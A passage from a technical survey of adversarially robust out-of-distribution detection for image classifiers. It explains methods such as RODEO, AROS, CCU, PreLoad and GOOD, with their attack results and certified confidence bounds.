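ATD still uses a collection of real outliers, and its performance depends on which collection is used. In *RODEO*, Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2025) replaced the outliers used to train ATD and ALOE with house numbers, handwritten digits or random noise. Both detectors became much worse at separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, especially under attack.

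A one-dimensional version of their theoretical argument shows why training on distant outliers works poorly. Suppose ID inputs vary around 0 and the test OOD inputs vary around 4, each with a standard deviation of 1, and an attacker can move any input by 0.5. Training on outliers centred at 4 puts the threshold halfway, at 2. The detector then wrongly rejects 6.7% of attacked ID inputs and wrongly accepts 6.7% of attacked OOD inputs. Training on outliers centred at 8 puts the threshold at 4, and the detector accepts 69% of attacked OOD inputs. Mirzaei and colleagues prove for Gaussian data that, under a small attack, the total error rises as the training outliers move further away.

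The training outliers also need to be varied. If they all lie on one side of the ID data, the detector accepts any test outlier on the opposite side. Outliers in every direction force it to learn a boundary that encloses the ID data.

RODEO creates outliers that are meant to be both near and varied:

1. Find words close in meaning to each ID class name, such as "nail" for "screw", and drop any that are too similar. Add phrases for defects, such as "broken screw".
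2. Add noise to an ID training image, stopping at a random point between 30% and 60% of the way to pure noise.
3. Remove the noise with a diffusion model, an image generator that works by gradual denoising. At each step, use CLIP's image and text embeddings to steer the result towards one of the new words.
4. Discard the result if CLIP still finds it too similar to the original class name.
5. Train a classifier on perturbed ID images and perturbed generated images, with one extra class for the generated ones, as in ATOM.

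Starting from a real ID image keeps the outlier close to the training data in style, and the random amount of noise makes some outliers closer than others.

The main attack on RODEO changed both ID and OOD images, with 1,000 PGD steps and ten random starts. Mirzaei and colleagues also used two standard sets of attacks, AutoAttack and Adaptive AutoAttack, and a black-box attack. Under PGD at 8/255, RODEO's average AUROC over several OOD sets fell from 93.2% to 69.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 88.1% to 64.7% on CIFAR-100. The lowest figures across the three white-box tests were 68.8% on CIFAR-10 and 63.2% on CIFAR-100. ATD scored 69.1% and 54.8% under the same PGD attack, so RODEO's advantage was 9.9 points on CIFAR-100 but only 0.4 points on CIFAR-10.

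The generated images were more useful for data that look unlike ordinary photographs. In another experiment, the researchers treated a single class as ID and the other classes in the dataset as OOD, then trained the same detector on outliers from different sources. These are AUROC values under PGD, in per cent:

| Training outliers | CIFAR-10 | Handwritten digits | Head CT scans | Average of six datasets |
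|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 15.2 | 11.6 | 0.5 | 7.1 |
| ImageNet photographs | 69.3 | 42.8 | 1.3 | 36.5 |
| Dream-OOD, another image generator | 24.7 | 51.4 | 1.2 | 22.7 |
| RODEO | 70.2 | 94.6 | 68.6 | 65.6 |

Ordinary photographs did almost as well as RODEO's images on CIFAR-10 and are much easier to obtain, but they gave practically no robustness on CT scans. RODEO requires a name for each ID class, and its AUROC under attack was only 14.9% on MVTec-AD, a collection of photographs of industrial products and their defects.

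### AROS and Lyapunov stability

AROS needs no outlier images. Hossein Mirzaei (also first author of the RODEO paper) and Mackenzie Mathis describe it in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*. An adversarially trained classifier without its last layer turns each image into an embedding. AROS fits a Gaussian to the training embeddings of each ID class. It then draws random points from each Gaussian and keeps only the very unlikely ones, which lie around the edge of the class and serve as artificial outliers.

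The embeddings then pass through a neural differential equation. An ordinary network changes its features in a fixed number of separate layers, whereas a neural differential equation changes them continuously, according to

dz/dt = h(z).

Here z is the list of features and h is a small network that determines how fast each feature changes. The embedding is the starting value z(0). A numerical solver computes z(5), and a final layer turns it into probabilities for "ID" and "OOD".

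Lyapunov stability describes how such a system responds to a small push. A marble at the bottom of a bowl stays near the bottom when nudged, and friction eventually brings it to rest there, whereas a marble balanced on top of a ball rolls away. A point z* is an equilibrium if h(z*) = 0, so that a system starting there never moves. The equilibrium is stable if, for every distance r, there is a distance δ such that a system starting within δ of z* always stays within r of it. If the system also returns to z* in the long run, the equilibrium is asymptotically stable.

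Suppose there is only one feature, and its displacement u from the equilibrium follows du/dt = −2u. By time 5, the displacement has shrunk by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. If the equation were du/dt = +2u, it would have grown by the same factor.

AROS tries to turn every training embedding, whether ID or artificial, into an asymptotically stable equilibrium. An attack that displaces an embedding slightly should then have little effect, because the equation moves the embedding back. With many features, the behaviour near an equilibrium depends on a matrix A, whose entry a_ij gives the effect of feature j on the rate of change of feature i. The equilibrium is asymptotically stable if every diagonal entry is negative and its absolute value exceeds the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Each feature's own tendency to return to equilibrium is then stronger than the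 combined effect of the other features on it.

The training loss has four terms that encourage these conditions. One is the usual cross-entropy for separating ID from artificial embeddings. Another penalises movement at the training embeddings, which should be equilibria. The last two are meant to make the diagonal entries negative and larger in magnitude than the rest of their rows. (The printed formula for the negative-diagonal term is exp(−Σ a_ii), which rewards positive entries. This is probably a misprint, since the researchers report that training produced stable points.) The final layer has orthogonal weights, meant to keep ID and OOD equilibria far apart.

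AROS has no robustness certificate and no guaranteed AUROC, so its robustness has to be judged by attacking it. The definition of stability requires only that some starting distance δ exists, however small. A change of 8/255 to the pixels may move the embedding by more than δ, and the equation may then carry it to the wrong equilibrium. The loss also only encourages stability at the training embeddings and does not prove it for new images.

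### Results for AROS

Mirzaei and Mathis attacked both ID and OOD images, using PGD with 1,000 steps and ten random starts, AutoAttack and Adaptive AutoAttack. They also ran the earlier defences through the same tests. The table gives AUROC, in per cent, at a radius of 8/255:

| ID data | OOD data | Detector | No attack | PGD | AutoAttack | Adaptive AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ALOE | 78.8 | 16.1 | 14.8 | 11.5 |
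| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ATD | 82.0 | 37.1 | 36.2 | 34.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | RODEO | 75.6 | 37.8 | 35.9 | 32.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AROS | 88.2 | 80.1 | 78.9 | 76.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | ATD | 57.5 | 12.1 | 10.5 | 9.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | RODEO | 61.5 | 29.0 | 28.3 | 26.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | AROS | 74.3 | 67.0 | 66.5 | 65.2 |

ATD and RODEO do much worse here than in their own papers because those papers averaged over several OOD sets, some as easy as handwritten digits. On LSUN, an easier set of scenes, RODEO scored slightly higher than AROS under PGD, at 85.1% against 82.4%.

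AROS also withstood the attack better than RODEO at a working threshold. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, the attack raised AROS's FPR95 from 39.3% to 45.2% and RODEO's from 42.9% to 81.3%. For ImageNet, at a radius of 4/255, AROS had AUROCs between 68.1% and 75.3% under PGD.

The stability terms made by far the largest difference. Training the same system with cross-entropy alone reduced its AUROC under PGD from 80.1% to 17.6%. Replacing the orthogonal layer with an ordinary one reduced it to 67.3%, while replacing the carefully chosen artificial outliers with random Gaussian noise reduced it only to 76.5%.

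### Masked gradients in neural differential equations

An earlier defence built on the same idea also resisted PGD and then failed against other attacks. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, designed image classifiers from differential equations whose stability they could prove. SONet uses such equations throughout, while SOBlock uses one only in the first layer of an otherwise ordinary network. Neither had any adversarial training. The table compares their accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent, with that of an adversarially trained network, at a radius of 0.031 (about 8/255):

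| Classifier | No attack | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | CW | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SONet | 89.36 | 61.62 | 24.25 | 11.20 | 15.10 |
| SOBlock | 91.57 | 62.35 | 55.43 | 0 | 11.68 |
| Adversarially trained | 76.29 | 45.24 | 44.70 | 39.77 | 65.97 |

Under PGD, SOBlock seemed to be the most robust of the three. But CW, an attack with a different loss whose gradients are harder to mask, reduced SOBlock's accuracy to zero. SPSA uses no gradients and instead estimates a direction from the outputs for slightly altered inputs. PGD should normally do at least as well as SPSA because it has access to the gradients. It did against the adversarially trained network but not against SOBlock, so SOBlock's gradients must have been misleading.

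Huang and colleagues traced the problem to the numerical solver. An adaptive solver adjusts its time steps to each input, taking longer steps where its estimate of the error is small. A slight change to the image can change these steps, which disturbs the gradient. With DOPRI5, a popular adaptive solver, a larger SOBlock kept 63.2% accuracy under 1,000 iterations of PGD. Versions with fixed time steps had 0%, although they were as accurate, or nearly as accurate, on unaltered images. The proof of stability applied whichever solver the network used, so it evidently gave no useful protection by itself.

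### How far AROS's own tests answer the doubt

AROS also solves its equation with a fifth-order Runge–Kutta method, from the same family as DOPRI5, so a similar effect is possible. However, the solver alone does not explain AROS's results. The version of AROS without the stability terms still contained the differential equation but had an AUROC of only 17.6% under PGD. An ordinary neural differential equation, with OpenMax as its score, had 14.2%.

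AutoAttack is also a partial answer, because it includes the gradient-free SquareAttack. Mirzaei and Mathis had to leave out the components that work only with more than two classes, but the remaining attacks lowered AUROC by only 1.2 points more than PGD. They also transferred attacks from other models at a radius of 16/255, with CIFAR-100 as the OOD data. As expected, these were weaker than a direct attack, leaving AUROC between 82.3% and 84.7%, compared with 70.3% for direct PGD at that radius.

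Adaptive AutoAttack is adaptive in that it adjusts its starting directions to the model and concentrates on the images that are easiest to perturb. It is not designed to get around a differential equation or an unreliable solver, so it does not supply the missing test of the defence.

One AROS result is hard to reconcile with real robustness. With an ordinary extractor in place of the robust one, AROS still had an AUROC of 56.7% under PGD at 8/255. ATD with an ordinary extractor had 2.9%, though on a different mix of OOD images. An attack of this size can usually move an ordinary network's embeddings a long way. AROS trains its equation only on embeddings of unaltered images and artificial outliers, so the equation is unlikely to undo such large displacements. Like SOBlock, this version of AROS resisted PGD without adversarial training.

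The stability terms could cause masking even if the solver were perfect. A system that shrinks every small displacement also shrinks each pixel's effect on the score, which is what the gradient measures. In the example with one feature, the gradient shrinks by a factor of 22,000, which could leave it smaller than the solver's errors. PGD would then move in more or less arbitrary directions, and its failure would be as little evidence of robustness as it was for ATOM.

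An attacker could avoid the differential equation by changing an OOD image until its embedding matches that of an ID image. If the two embeddings are close enough, every later stage produces similar outputs for both, and the attack needs gradients only from the extractor. This should succeed easily against the version with an ordinary extractor unless the reported robustness is real. A second check would compute gradients with short, fixed time steps and then test the altered images on the original detector. The attack should also optimise the difference between the two final logits, because a probability that rounds to 0 or 1 provides no gradient.

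AROS's designers ran all of these tests themselves. ATOM's weakness became clear only when another group attacked its released models. AROS's code and trained models are also public, so outsiders can test it the same way. Until such a test confirms the 76.4% AUROC under Adaptive AutoAttack, that figure is best read as an upper limit on AROS's worst-case AUROC for that pair of datasets.

### Two training methods from 2025

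Li, Chang and Chen (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, also train without outlier images. Their network learns embeddings on a sphere and in a hyperbolic space, a curved space suited to hierarchies, and the detector uses the nearest-neighbour score. Adversarial training can make the loss change abruptly as the network's weights change, which makes it hard to settle on good weights. At each step, the method therefore moves the weights in the direction that raises the loss, then uses the gradient at that point for the update. This favours weights that still work well after small changes.

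Their average AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 95.77% without an attack and 94.70% under ten steps of PGD at 8/255. These attacks seem to have been weak against the detection score. On CIFAR-100, PGD raised AUROC from 87.26% to 88.13%, although a successful attack on the score would have lowered it. ATOM had an AUROC of 72.56% under PGD on CIFAR-10 in this study, while Azizmalayeri and colleagues had measured 6.7% with a two-sided attack on the score. The results of Li and colleagues are therefore not comparable with those for ATD, RODEO or AROS.

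Also in 2025, Botschen, Kirchheim and Ortmeier applied adversarial outlier exposure to the energy function. Their approach is related to ALOE's treatment of outliers, but it acts on the overall level of the logits, which does not affect ALOE's loss on the class probabilities.

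## Guaranteed low confidence far from the training data

ALOE, ATOM, ATD, RODEO and AROS have no proof of robustness. The first proofs that a neural network's confidence stays low applied to inputs far from the training data and to regions around random noise. These guarantees give almost no protection against slightly altered photographs.

### Radial basis function networks

The radial basis function networks that Hein and colleagues proved to be uncertain far from their training data store examples x_l and compare each new input with them. The logit of class k is

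f_k(x) = Σ_l α_kl exp( −γ‖x − x_l‖² ),

where α_kl is the weight that class k gives to example l. Each exponential equals 1 at its stored example and falls towards zero with distance, faster if γ is large. Far from all the examples, every logit is close to zero, so the classes are almost equally probable.

The theorem includes an explicit distance. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest stored example. For each pair of classes, add up the absolute differences between their weights, and let A be the largest of these sums. Every class probability lies within ε of 1/K if

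r² ≥ (1/γ) · log( A / log(1 + Kε) ).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that γ = 1, A = 100 and there are ten classes. Every class probability is between 9% and 11% once r reaches 2.64. Weights ten times as large would increase this distance only to 3.04.

Hein and colleagues called a similar result for neural networks an important open problem. They considered adding a density model, which estimates how common inputs like x are, but thought it less promising because such models had rated some OOD images as highly probable. They instead changed the training, which produced CEDA and ACET. A year later, Meinke and Hein returned to density models and chose one simple enough to control.

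### How CCU works

Their method, Certified Certain Uncertainty (CCU), combines a classifier with two density models, one for ID images and one for outliers. Write p_f(y|x) for the classifier's own probability of class y, and p(x|in) and p(x|out) for the two densities. CCU's final probability is

p(y|x) = [ p_f(y|x) · p(x|in) + (λ/K) · p(x|out) ] / [ p(x|in) + λ · p(x|out) ].

This is a weighted average of the classifier's answer and the uniform distribution. The classifier's answer gets most of the weight where the ID density is higher, and the uniform distribution gets most of it where the outlier density is higher. The constant λ is the prior probability of an OOD input divided by that of an ID input, and Meinke and Hein set it to 1.

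When a ten-class classifier is 99% confident, CCU's confidence is 54.5% if the ID and outlier densities are equal, and 10.9% if the outlier density is 100 times the ID density. The averaging never changes which class has the highest probability, so it does not affect accuracy.

Each density is a mixture of 100 Gaussians. A Gaussian with centre μ and width σ contributes an amount proportional to exp(−d(x, μ)²/2σ²). Here d is a Mahalanobis-type distance on the pixel values that gives more weight to changes in directions where the training images vary little.

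Meinke and Hein trained the classifier and both mixtures together, using 80 Million Tiny Images as the outliers. Without the mixtures, the training objective would reduce to outlier exposure. CCU's test error on CIFAR-10 was 5.8%, compared with 5.6% for a standard classifier. CCU's AUROC was 94.2% with unaltered CIFAR-100 images as the OOD data, about one point below that of outlier exposure.

### Why the outlier Gaussians must be wider

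The low-confidence guarantee depends on the widths of the Gaussians. In a one-dimensional example, both densities are centred at 0, the ID density has width 1 and the outlier density has width 2. The ratio of the ID density to the outlier density at distance r is then 2·exp(−3r²/8), which is 2 at the centre, 0.07 at r = 3 and 0.0002 at r = 5. With ten classes, CCU's confidence at these points cannot exceed 70%, 15.8% and 10.02% respectively, however confident the classifier is.

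If the widths were reversed, the ratio would grow with distance and the classifier would end up with all the weight. Equal widths would not guarantee low confidence either. With both widths at 1 and the outlier centre moved to 4, the ratio is exp(8 − 4x), which grows without limit as x decreases. A ReLU network that becomes overconfident in that direction would then determine the final confidence.

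Meinke and Hein's theorem requires every outlier Gaussian to be wider than every in-distribution Gaussian. For any tolerance ε, it gives a distance from the training data beyond which the model assigns no class a probability above (1 + ε)/K, where K is the number of classes. Confidence therefore tends to 1/K as the distance grows. The required distance is larger when the two kinds of Gaussian have similar widths.

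The theorem holds for any classifier, even a ReLU network whose confidence tends to 1, because the classifier's confidence can never exceed 1 and its weight in the average shrinks towards zero. Training could violate the condition on the widths, so after every step the researchers reset any outlier width that was less than twice the largest ID width.

### A ceiling over a whole ball

CCU also has a proved ceiling on confidence throughout a ball around an input x₀, where R is the radius in the distance d:

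max p(y|x) ≤ (1/K) · (1 + Kb/λ) / (1 + b/λ), where the maximum runs over all x with d(x, x₀) ≤ R.

Here b is an upper limit on the density ratio p(x|in)/p(x|out) in the ball:

b = Σ_k α_k exp( −max{d(x₀, μ_k) − R, 0}² / 2σ_k² ) / Σ_l β_l exp( −(d(x₀, ν_l) + R)² / 2θ_l² ).

The ID Gaussians have centres μ_k, widths σ_k and weights α_k, and the outlier Gaussians have centres ν_l, widths θ_l and weights β_l. The numerator is computed as if the attacker had moved the input the full distance R towards every ID centre, and the denominator as if the attacker had moved it the full distance R away from every outlier centre. A single input can rarely meet all these conditions, so the true maximum is usually well below the upper bound.

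With ten classes and λ = 1, the ceiling depends on b as follows:

| Density ratio b | Ceiling on confidence |
|---|---|
| 0.011 | 11.0% |
| 0.1 | 18.2% |
| 1 | 55.0% |
| 10 | 91.8% |

The guarantee is therefore useful only if the outlier density is much higher than the in-distribution density everywhere in the ball. Because the confidence ceiling b increases with the radius R, a simple numerical search can find the largest ball that keeps b at or below a chosen level.

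### Attacks inside CCU's certified balls

Meinke and Hein took 200 images of uniform noise and found the largest ball around each in which CCU's confidence provably stays below 1.1/K, or 11% for ten classes. They then attacked ten detectors inside these balls, using PGD with 500 steps and 50 random restarts. An attack succeeded if the noise ended up with a higher score than the median ID image. These are the success rates, in per cent:

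| Detector | MNIST | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ODIN | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mahalanobis | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Deep ensemble | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Outlier exposure | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 99.0 | 73.5 | 90.5 | 100 |
| Training with generated outliers | 43.5 | 0 | 100 | 89.5 |
| ACET, trained on photographs | 0 | 3.0 | 0 | 3.5 |
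| CCU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The deep ensemble averages the outputs of five networks, and Monte Carlo dropout measures how much the output varies when random units are switched off. Neither method helped much against an attack that could target it directly.

The researchers chose the balls to fit CCU's proof, so CCU could not have failed this test, and only the other detectors' results are informative. ACET did almost as well as CCU, with an AUROC of 99.9% on CIFAR-10, but it has no guarantee.

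The certified balls are large, and some of the attacked images looked quite different from the original noise. If a ball contained a real CIFAR-10 image, the guarantee would force low confidence on an image that CCU should accept. Meinke and Hein checked all 200 balls for each dataset and found no training or test images in them.

A ceiling of 11% is not quite low enough to separate noise from every real image, because CCU's confidence was below 11% on 5.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images. For the 200 balls, the AUROC is guaranteed to be at least 94.7% on CIFAR-10 and 98.7% on CIFAR-100, which is what it would be if confidence reached its ceiling in every ball. Under the actual attacks, the AUROC was still 100%.

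The guaranteed ceiling on confidence is also slightly above the usual working threshold, which accepts 95% of the CIFAR-10 test images. More than 5% of those images score below 11%, so the threshold must be slightly lower than 11%. The proof therefore does not rule out that the detector accepts an altered noise image. A guarantee at this threshold would require a lower ceiling and hence smaller balls.

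### Why the guarantee fails for photographs

Photographs of unfamiliar objects are much closer to the ID data than noise is. A mixture of 100 Gaussians fitted to pixel values can easily tell noise from photographs, but probably not chimpanzees from dogs. The two densities may well be similar near a chimpanzee photograph, in which case the ceiling on confidence is 55% or more. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that an attack could make CCU overconfident on their chimpanzee image.

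They also tested CCU with their usual attacks, which changed each pixel value by at most 0.01. These are AUROC values, in per cent, for CIFAR-10 classifiers:

| OOD images | CCU, no attack | CCU, attacked | CCU, guaranteed | Outlier exposure, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 93.0 | 23.3 | 0 | 11.0 |
| House numbers | 97.1 | 14.8 | 0 | 3.7 |
| Classrooms | 99.3 | 38.2 | 0 | 20.0 |
| Uniform noise | 100 | 100 | 0 | 75.7 |

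CCU resisted the attacks somewhat better than outlier exposure but did much worse than chance on all three sets of photographs. For an MNIST classifier with handwritten letters as the OOD data and a radius of 0.3, however, CCU had an adversarial AUROC of 3.1%, compared with 50.9% for outlier exposure and 31.4% for a standard classifier.

The guaranteed AUROC of zero on noise is compatible with Meinke and Hein's result because the two tests used regions of different shapes. CCU's certified balls are ellipsoids in pixel space, long in directions where the training images vary a lot and thin in the others. The longest axis can be 1,000 times as long as the shortest. An l-infinity ball is a cube, and CCU's proof covers the cube only if the proof also covers an ellipsoid large enough to contain it.

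For CIFAR-10, the corners of the cube are √3,072 × 0.01, or about 0.55, from its centre. To be sure of containing them, the ellipsoid must extend at least 0.55 along its shortest axis. It could then extend about 550 along its longest axis, ten times the distance between opposite corners of the box of valid images. Such an ellipsoid reaches areas where the ID density is high, so the ceiling becomes too high to be useful. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that even for uniform noise, the ceilings were higher than CCU's highest confidence on any ID test image. They attribute the lack of a guarantee for noise to this mismatch between the cube and the ellipsoid, but for images close to the ID data, CCU's bounds would fail even without it.

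### Bayesian networks

Other methods reduce overconfidence far away without modelling the density of the images. Ordinary training produces a single set of weights, whereas a Bayesian network has a probability distribution over weights and averages its predictions over it. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, showed that a Gaussian distribution over the last layer's weights is enough to keep a two-class network's confidence below a limit less than 1. The confidence is approximately

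σ( |m(x)| / √(1 + (π/8)·v(x)) ), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)),

where m(x) is the average logit and v(x) is its variance. When a factor α multiplies the input, the average logit eventually grows in proportion to α and the variance in proportion to α². The numerator and the denominator then grow at the same rate, so the confidence settles at a constant.

This constant can still be high. The confidence settles at about 83% if the average logit and its standard deviation grow equally fast, and at about 99% if the average grows three times as fast.

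The researchers also tried the method on classifiers with more than two classes, which the proof does not cover. They tested it on uniform noise images multiplied by 2,000. On CIFAR-10, the Bayesian last layer reduced the average confidence from 98.7% to 17.4% and raised AUROC from 10.9% to 100%. On MNIST, the average confidence with the Bayesian layer was still 99.9%, and AUROC was only 9.6%.

A second paper by the same researchers, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), adds to each logit a random term whose variance grows with α³. The fraction in the formula then shrinks like 1/√α, and under the paper's approximations, confidence tends to 1/K for any number of classes. The added variance is close to zero near the training data, so the basic version preserves the network's ordinary predictions but hardly affects nearby OOD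 images. A version that adds similar terms for the hidden layers does affect them. It reduced the average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from 29.8% to 24.2%, in a test whose OOD images had not been altered to fool it.

### An extra class that grows faster

Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, obtain a far-away guarantee without a Bayesian network. Their method, PreLoad, adds an outlier class, as ATOM does, but calculates its logit from the squares of the features:

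z_{K+1}(x) = Σ_j w_j g_j(x)² + b, with every w_j positive.

Here g_j(x) is the j-th feature in the layer before the output. The ordinary logits are linear in the features, so the outlier logit eventually overtakes them if the features keep growing. For a ReLU network, this provably happens along almost every ray from the origin.

The outlier logit may overtake the ordinary logits only far from the training data. Suppose there is only one feature, g, and the leading ordinary logit is 5g while the outlier logit is 0.01g². At g = 10 the logits are 50 and 1, so the network is almost certain of the ordinary class. The outlier logit becomes the larger one only when g exceeds 500.

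Rashid and colleagues tested their method on uniform noise multiplied by 10,000 and on six ordinary OOD sets, without an attack. These are FPR95 values, in per cent, for CIFAR-10 classifiers:

| Method | Scaled noise | Ordinary OOD sets |
|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier | 100 | 51.1 |
| Gaussian mixture on the features | 0 | 38.0 |
| Outlier exposure | 100 | 11.7 |
| Ordinary outlier class | 20.0 | 5.7 |
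| PreLoad | 0 | 6.0 |

Performance on the scaled noise poorly predicted performance on the ordinary sets. The Gaussian mixture rejected all the scaled noise and outlier exposure accepted all of it, yet the Gaussian mixture accepted more than three times as many ordinary OOD images. Squaring the features fixed the overconfidence far from the training data, but an outlier class without this change did equally well on ordinary images.

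### Why a limit at infinity does not stop small changes

A guarantee at infinity applies only beyond some distance, so two classifiers can both satisfy it and still behave completely differently closer in. An attack on a photograph stays entirely within that distance. No two valid CIFAR-10 images are more than about 55 apart in Euclidean distance, and an attack that changes each pixel value by up to 0.01 moves an image by at most 0.55. The chimpanzee photograph is therefore about as close to the training data after the attack as before it.

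Inside that region, the mechanisms behind the guarantees do little to stop attacks. The Bayesian method adds little variance there, and an attacker can lower PreLoad's outlier logit, like any other output, by following its gradient. Even training on perturbed outliers did not make ATOM's outlier class reliable. Rashid and colleagues leave training on adversarial examples to future work.

Attack results do exist for a related family of models. *Posterior Network*, by Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), learns a density over the network's features and converts it into a number of imaginary observations for each class. Few observations mean high uncertainty. *Natural Posterior Network* (2021) introduces a later version and proves that, under mild conditions, the number of imaginary observations approaches zero far from the training data for almost any input, so the prediction returns to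 a fixed prior.

In *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (2020), Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues attacked the original Posterior Network and three related models by following the gradient of their uncertainty scores. Small changes to the inputs could make the models confident about OOD inputs and uncertain about ID inputs. They did not test the later version, but their results show that basing uncertainty on a learned density is not enough to make a detector robust.

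Protection against small changes to realistic outliers requires an upper bound on the model's confidence throughout the perturbation ball around each one. ProoD, a later defence from Hein's group, provides both these bounds and a guarantee of low confidence far from the training data, and the two guarantees require separate proofs.

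## Certified confidence bounds around outlier images: GOOD and ProoD

Bitterwolf and colleagues proved that one of their classifiers is less than 22.7% confident on every image within 0.01 of the chimpanzee photograph. They trained it with GOOD (Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection), which resembles ACET but lowers a proven upper bound on the confidence around each outlier, rather than the highest confidence that an attack finds there. ProoD applies the proof to a small separate network instead, so the main classifier can be as large and accurate as any other.

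### Interval bound propagation

Both methods compute their ceilings with interval bound propagation (IBP), which replaces every number in the network with a range that is certain to contain it. For example, a neuron with weights 2 and −1 and no added constant might receive two inputs of 0.5. If an attacker can change each input by up to 0.1, both lie between 0.4 and 0.6. The output is highest when the first input is 0.6 and the second is 0.4, and lowest when these values are swapped, so it must lie between 2 × 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.2 and 2 × 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8.

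For a whole layer, IBP splits the weight matrix into its positive entries W₊ and its negative entries W₋:

upper(out) = σ( W₊ · upper(in) + W₋ · lower(in) + b ),

lower(out) = σ( W₊ · lower(in) + W₋ · upper(in) + b ).

Here b is the layer's bias vector and σ is the ReLU function. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to the two ends of a range gives the ends of the new range. Each layer's output ranges become the next layer's input ranges, and the calculation takes about as much computation as two ordinary forward passes through the network.

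The range is exact for a single neuron but usually too wide after several layers, because IBP ignores that neurons share inputs. In the example, a second neuron with weights 2 and 1 would have an output between 1.2 and 1.8. If a neuron in the next layer subtracts this output from the first neuron's output, the first input cancels out, and the result, −2 times the second input, lies between −1.2 and −0.8. IBP instead combines the extremes of the two neurons' ranges and gets −1.6 to −0.4, which is three times as wide. To reach −0.4, the first input would have to be 0.6 for one neuron and 0.4 for the other at the same time.

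These errors build up with depth. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) analyses networks of linear layers without ReLUs. With two weight matrices, the true width of the output range depends on the absolute values of the product W₂W₁, in which terms of opposite sign cancel. IBP takes the absolute values of each matrix before multiplying, so nothing cancels. With random initial weights, the ratio of the true width to the IBP width shrinks exponentially as layers are added. It also shrinks as layers get wider, but more slowly.

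Training that minimises the IBP bounds also makes them tighter, but it tends to make networks less accurate. Mao and colleagues show that for IBP to be exact on a two-layer linear network with d inputs and d outputs, at most 2d − 1 of the d² signs in the combined matrix can be chosen freely (19 of 100 when d = 10). Such restrictions limit what a network can learn, which helps explain the lower accuracy. Loose bounds are still valid, so although they may fail to prove that a detector is robust, they never certify a vulnerable one.

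### From logit differences to a ceiling on confidence

The probability of class k depends only on how far its logit f_k lies above or below the others:

p_k = 1 / Σ_l exp( −(f_k − f_l) ).

GOOD computes an upper bound u_kl on each difference f_k − f_l over the whole ball. It could bound the two logits separately and subtract, but that would lose whatever they have in common. It instead subtracts the two classes' weights in the last layer and applies the IBP rule to the result. The ceiling on confidence is then

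max Conf ≤ max_k 1 / Σ_l exp( −u_kl ), with u_kk = 0.

With ten classes, a class whose logit can exceed each of the others by at most 0.5 has a probability of at most 15.5%. The ceiling rises to 23.2% for a lead of 1 and 94.3% for a lead of 5. A low ceiling therefore requires almost equal logits throughout the ball. Networks trained without IBP are far from meeting this requirement. For the outlier-exposure classifiers of Bitterwolf and colleagues, the average ceiling was 100% on every OOD set, even uniform noise.

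### How GOOD trains the ceiling down

GOOD adds a term for the outliers to the usual cross-entropy loss. If U(z) is the largest of all the bounds u_kl around an outlier z, the training loss is

(1/N) Σ_i L_CE(y_i, f(x_i)) + (κ/M) Σ_j log( U(z_j)²/2 + 1 ).

There are N labelled ID images and M outliers, and κ sets the weight of the second term. The logarithm is needed because U can start out orders of magnitude larger than the cross-entropy loss, and with the logarithm, a U of 1,000 contributes only about 13 to the sum. For small U the term is close to U²/2, so training can still make fine adjustments once the bounds are low.

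Even with the logarithm, introducing the full outlier term at once makes the network give uniform probabilities for every input, including ID images, and the network does not recover. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore gradually increased both κ and the radius. For CIFAR-10 and house numbers, they also started from a network already trained with CEDA.

The full method, GOOD-100, applies the outlier term to the whole ball around every outlier. This works badly on CIFAR-10 because the training outliers come from 80 Million Tiny Images, which still contains pictures of the CIFAR-10 classes. If an "outlier" shows a dog, the network can hardly guarantee low confidence around it without also becoming less confident about the dogs it should recognise.

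The quantile version of GOOD certifies only the easier outliers. Each training step sorts the 128 outliers in the batch by their outlier term. GOOD-80 trains on the whole ball around each of the 80% with the lowest values. For the rest, it sets the radius to zero, so training lowers confidence only on the image itself. ATOM skips the hardest outliers for a similar reason, but GOOD-80 still uses them as ordinary outliers.

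### GOOD's guarantees for house numbers and CIFAR-10

Bitterwolf and colleagues used a radius of 0.03 for house numbers and 0.01 for CIFAR-10. The OOD images are from CIFAR-10 for the house-number classifiers and from CIFAR-100 for the CIFAR-10 classifiers. The last three columns give AUROC, and all figures are in per cent:

| Classifier | Training | Accuracy | No attack | Attacked | Guaranteed |
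|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | Outlier exposure | 95.5 | 100.0 | 62.5 | 0 |
| House numbers | ACET | 96.0 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 0 |
| House numbers | GOOD-80 | 96.3 | 100.0 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| House numbers | GOOD-100 | 96.3 | 99.7 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Outlier exposure | 90.7 | 92.4 | 11.0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | ACET | 89.3 | 90.7 | 74.5 | 0 |
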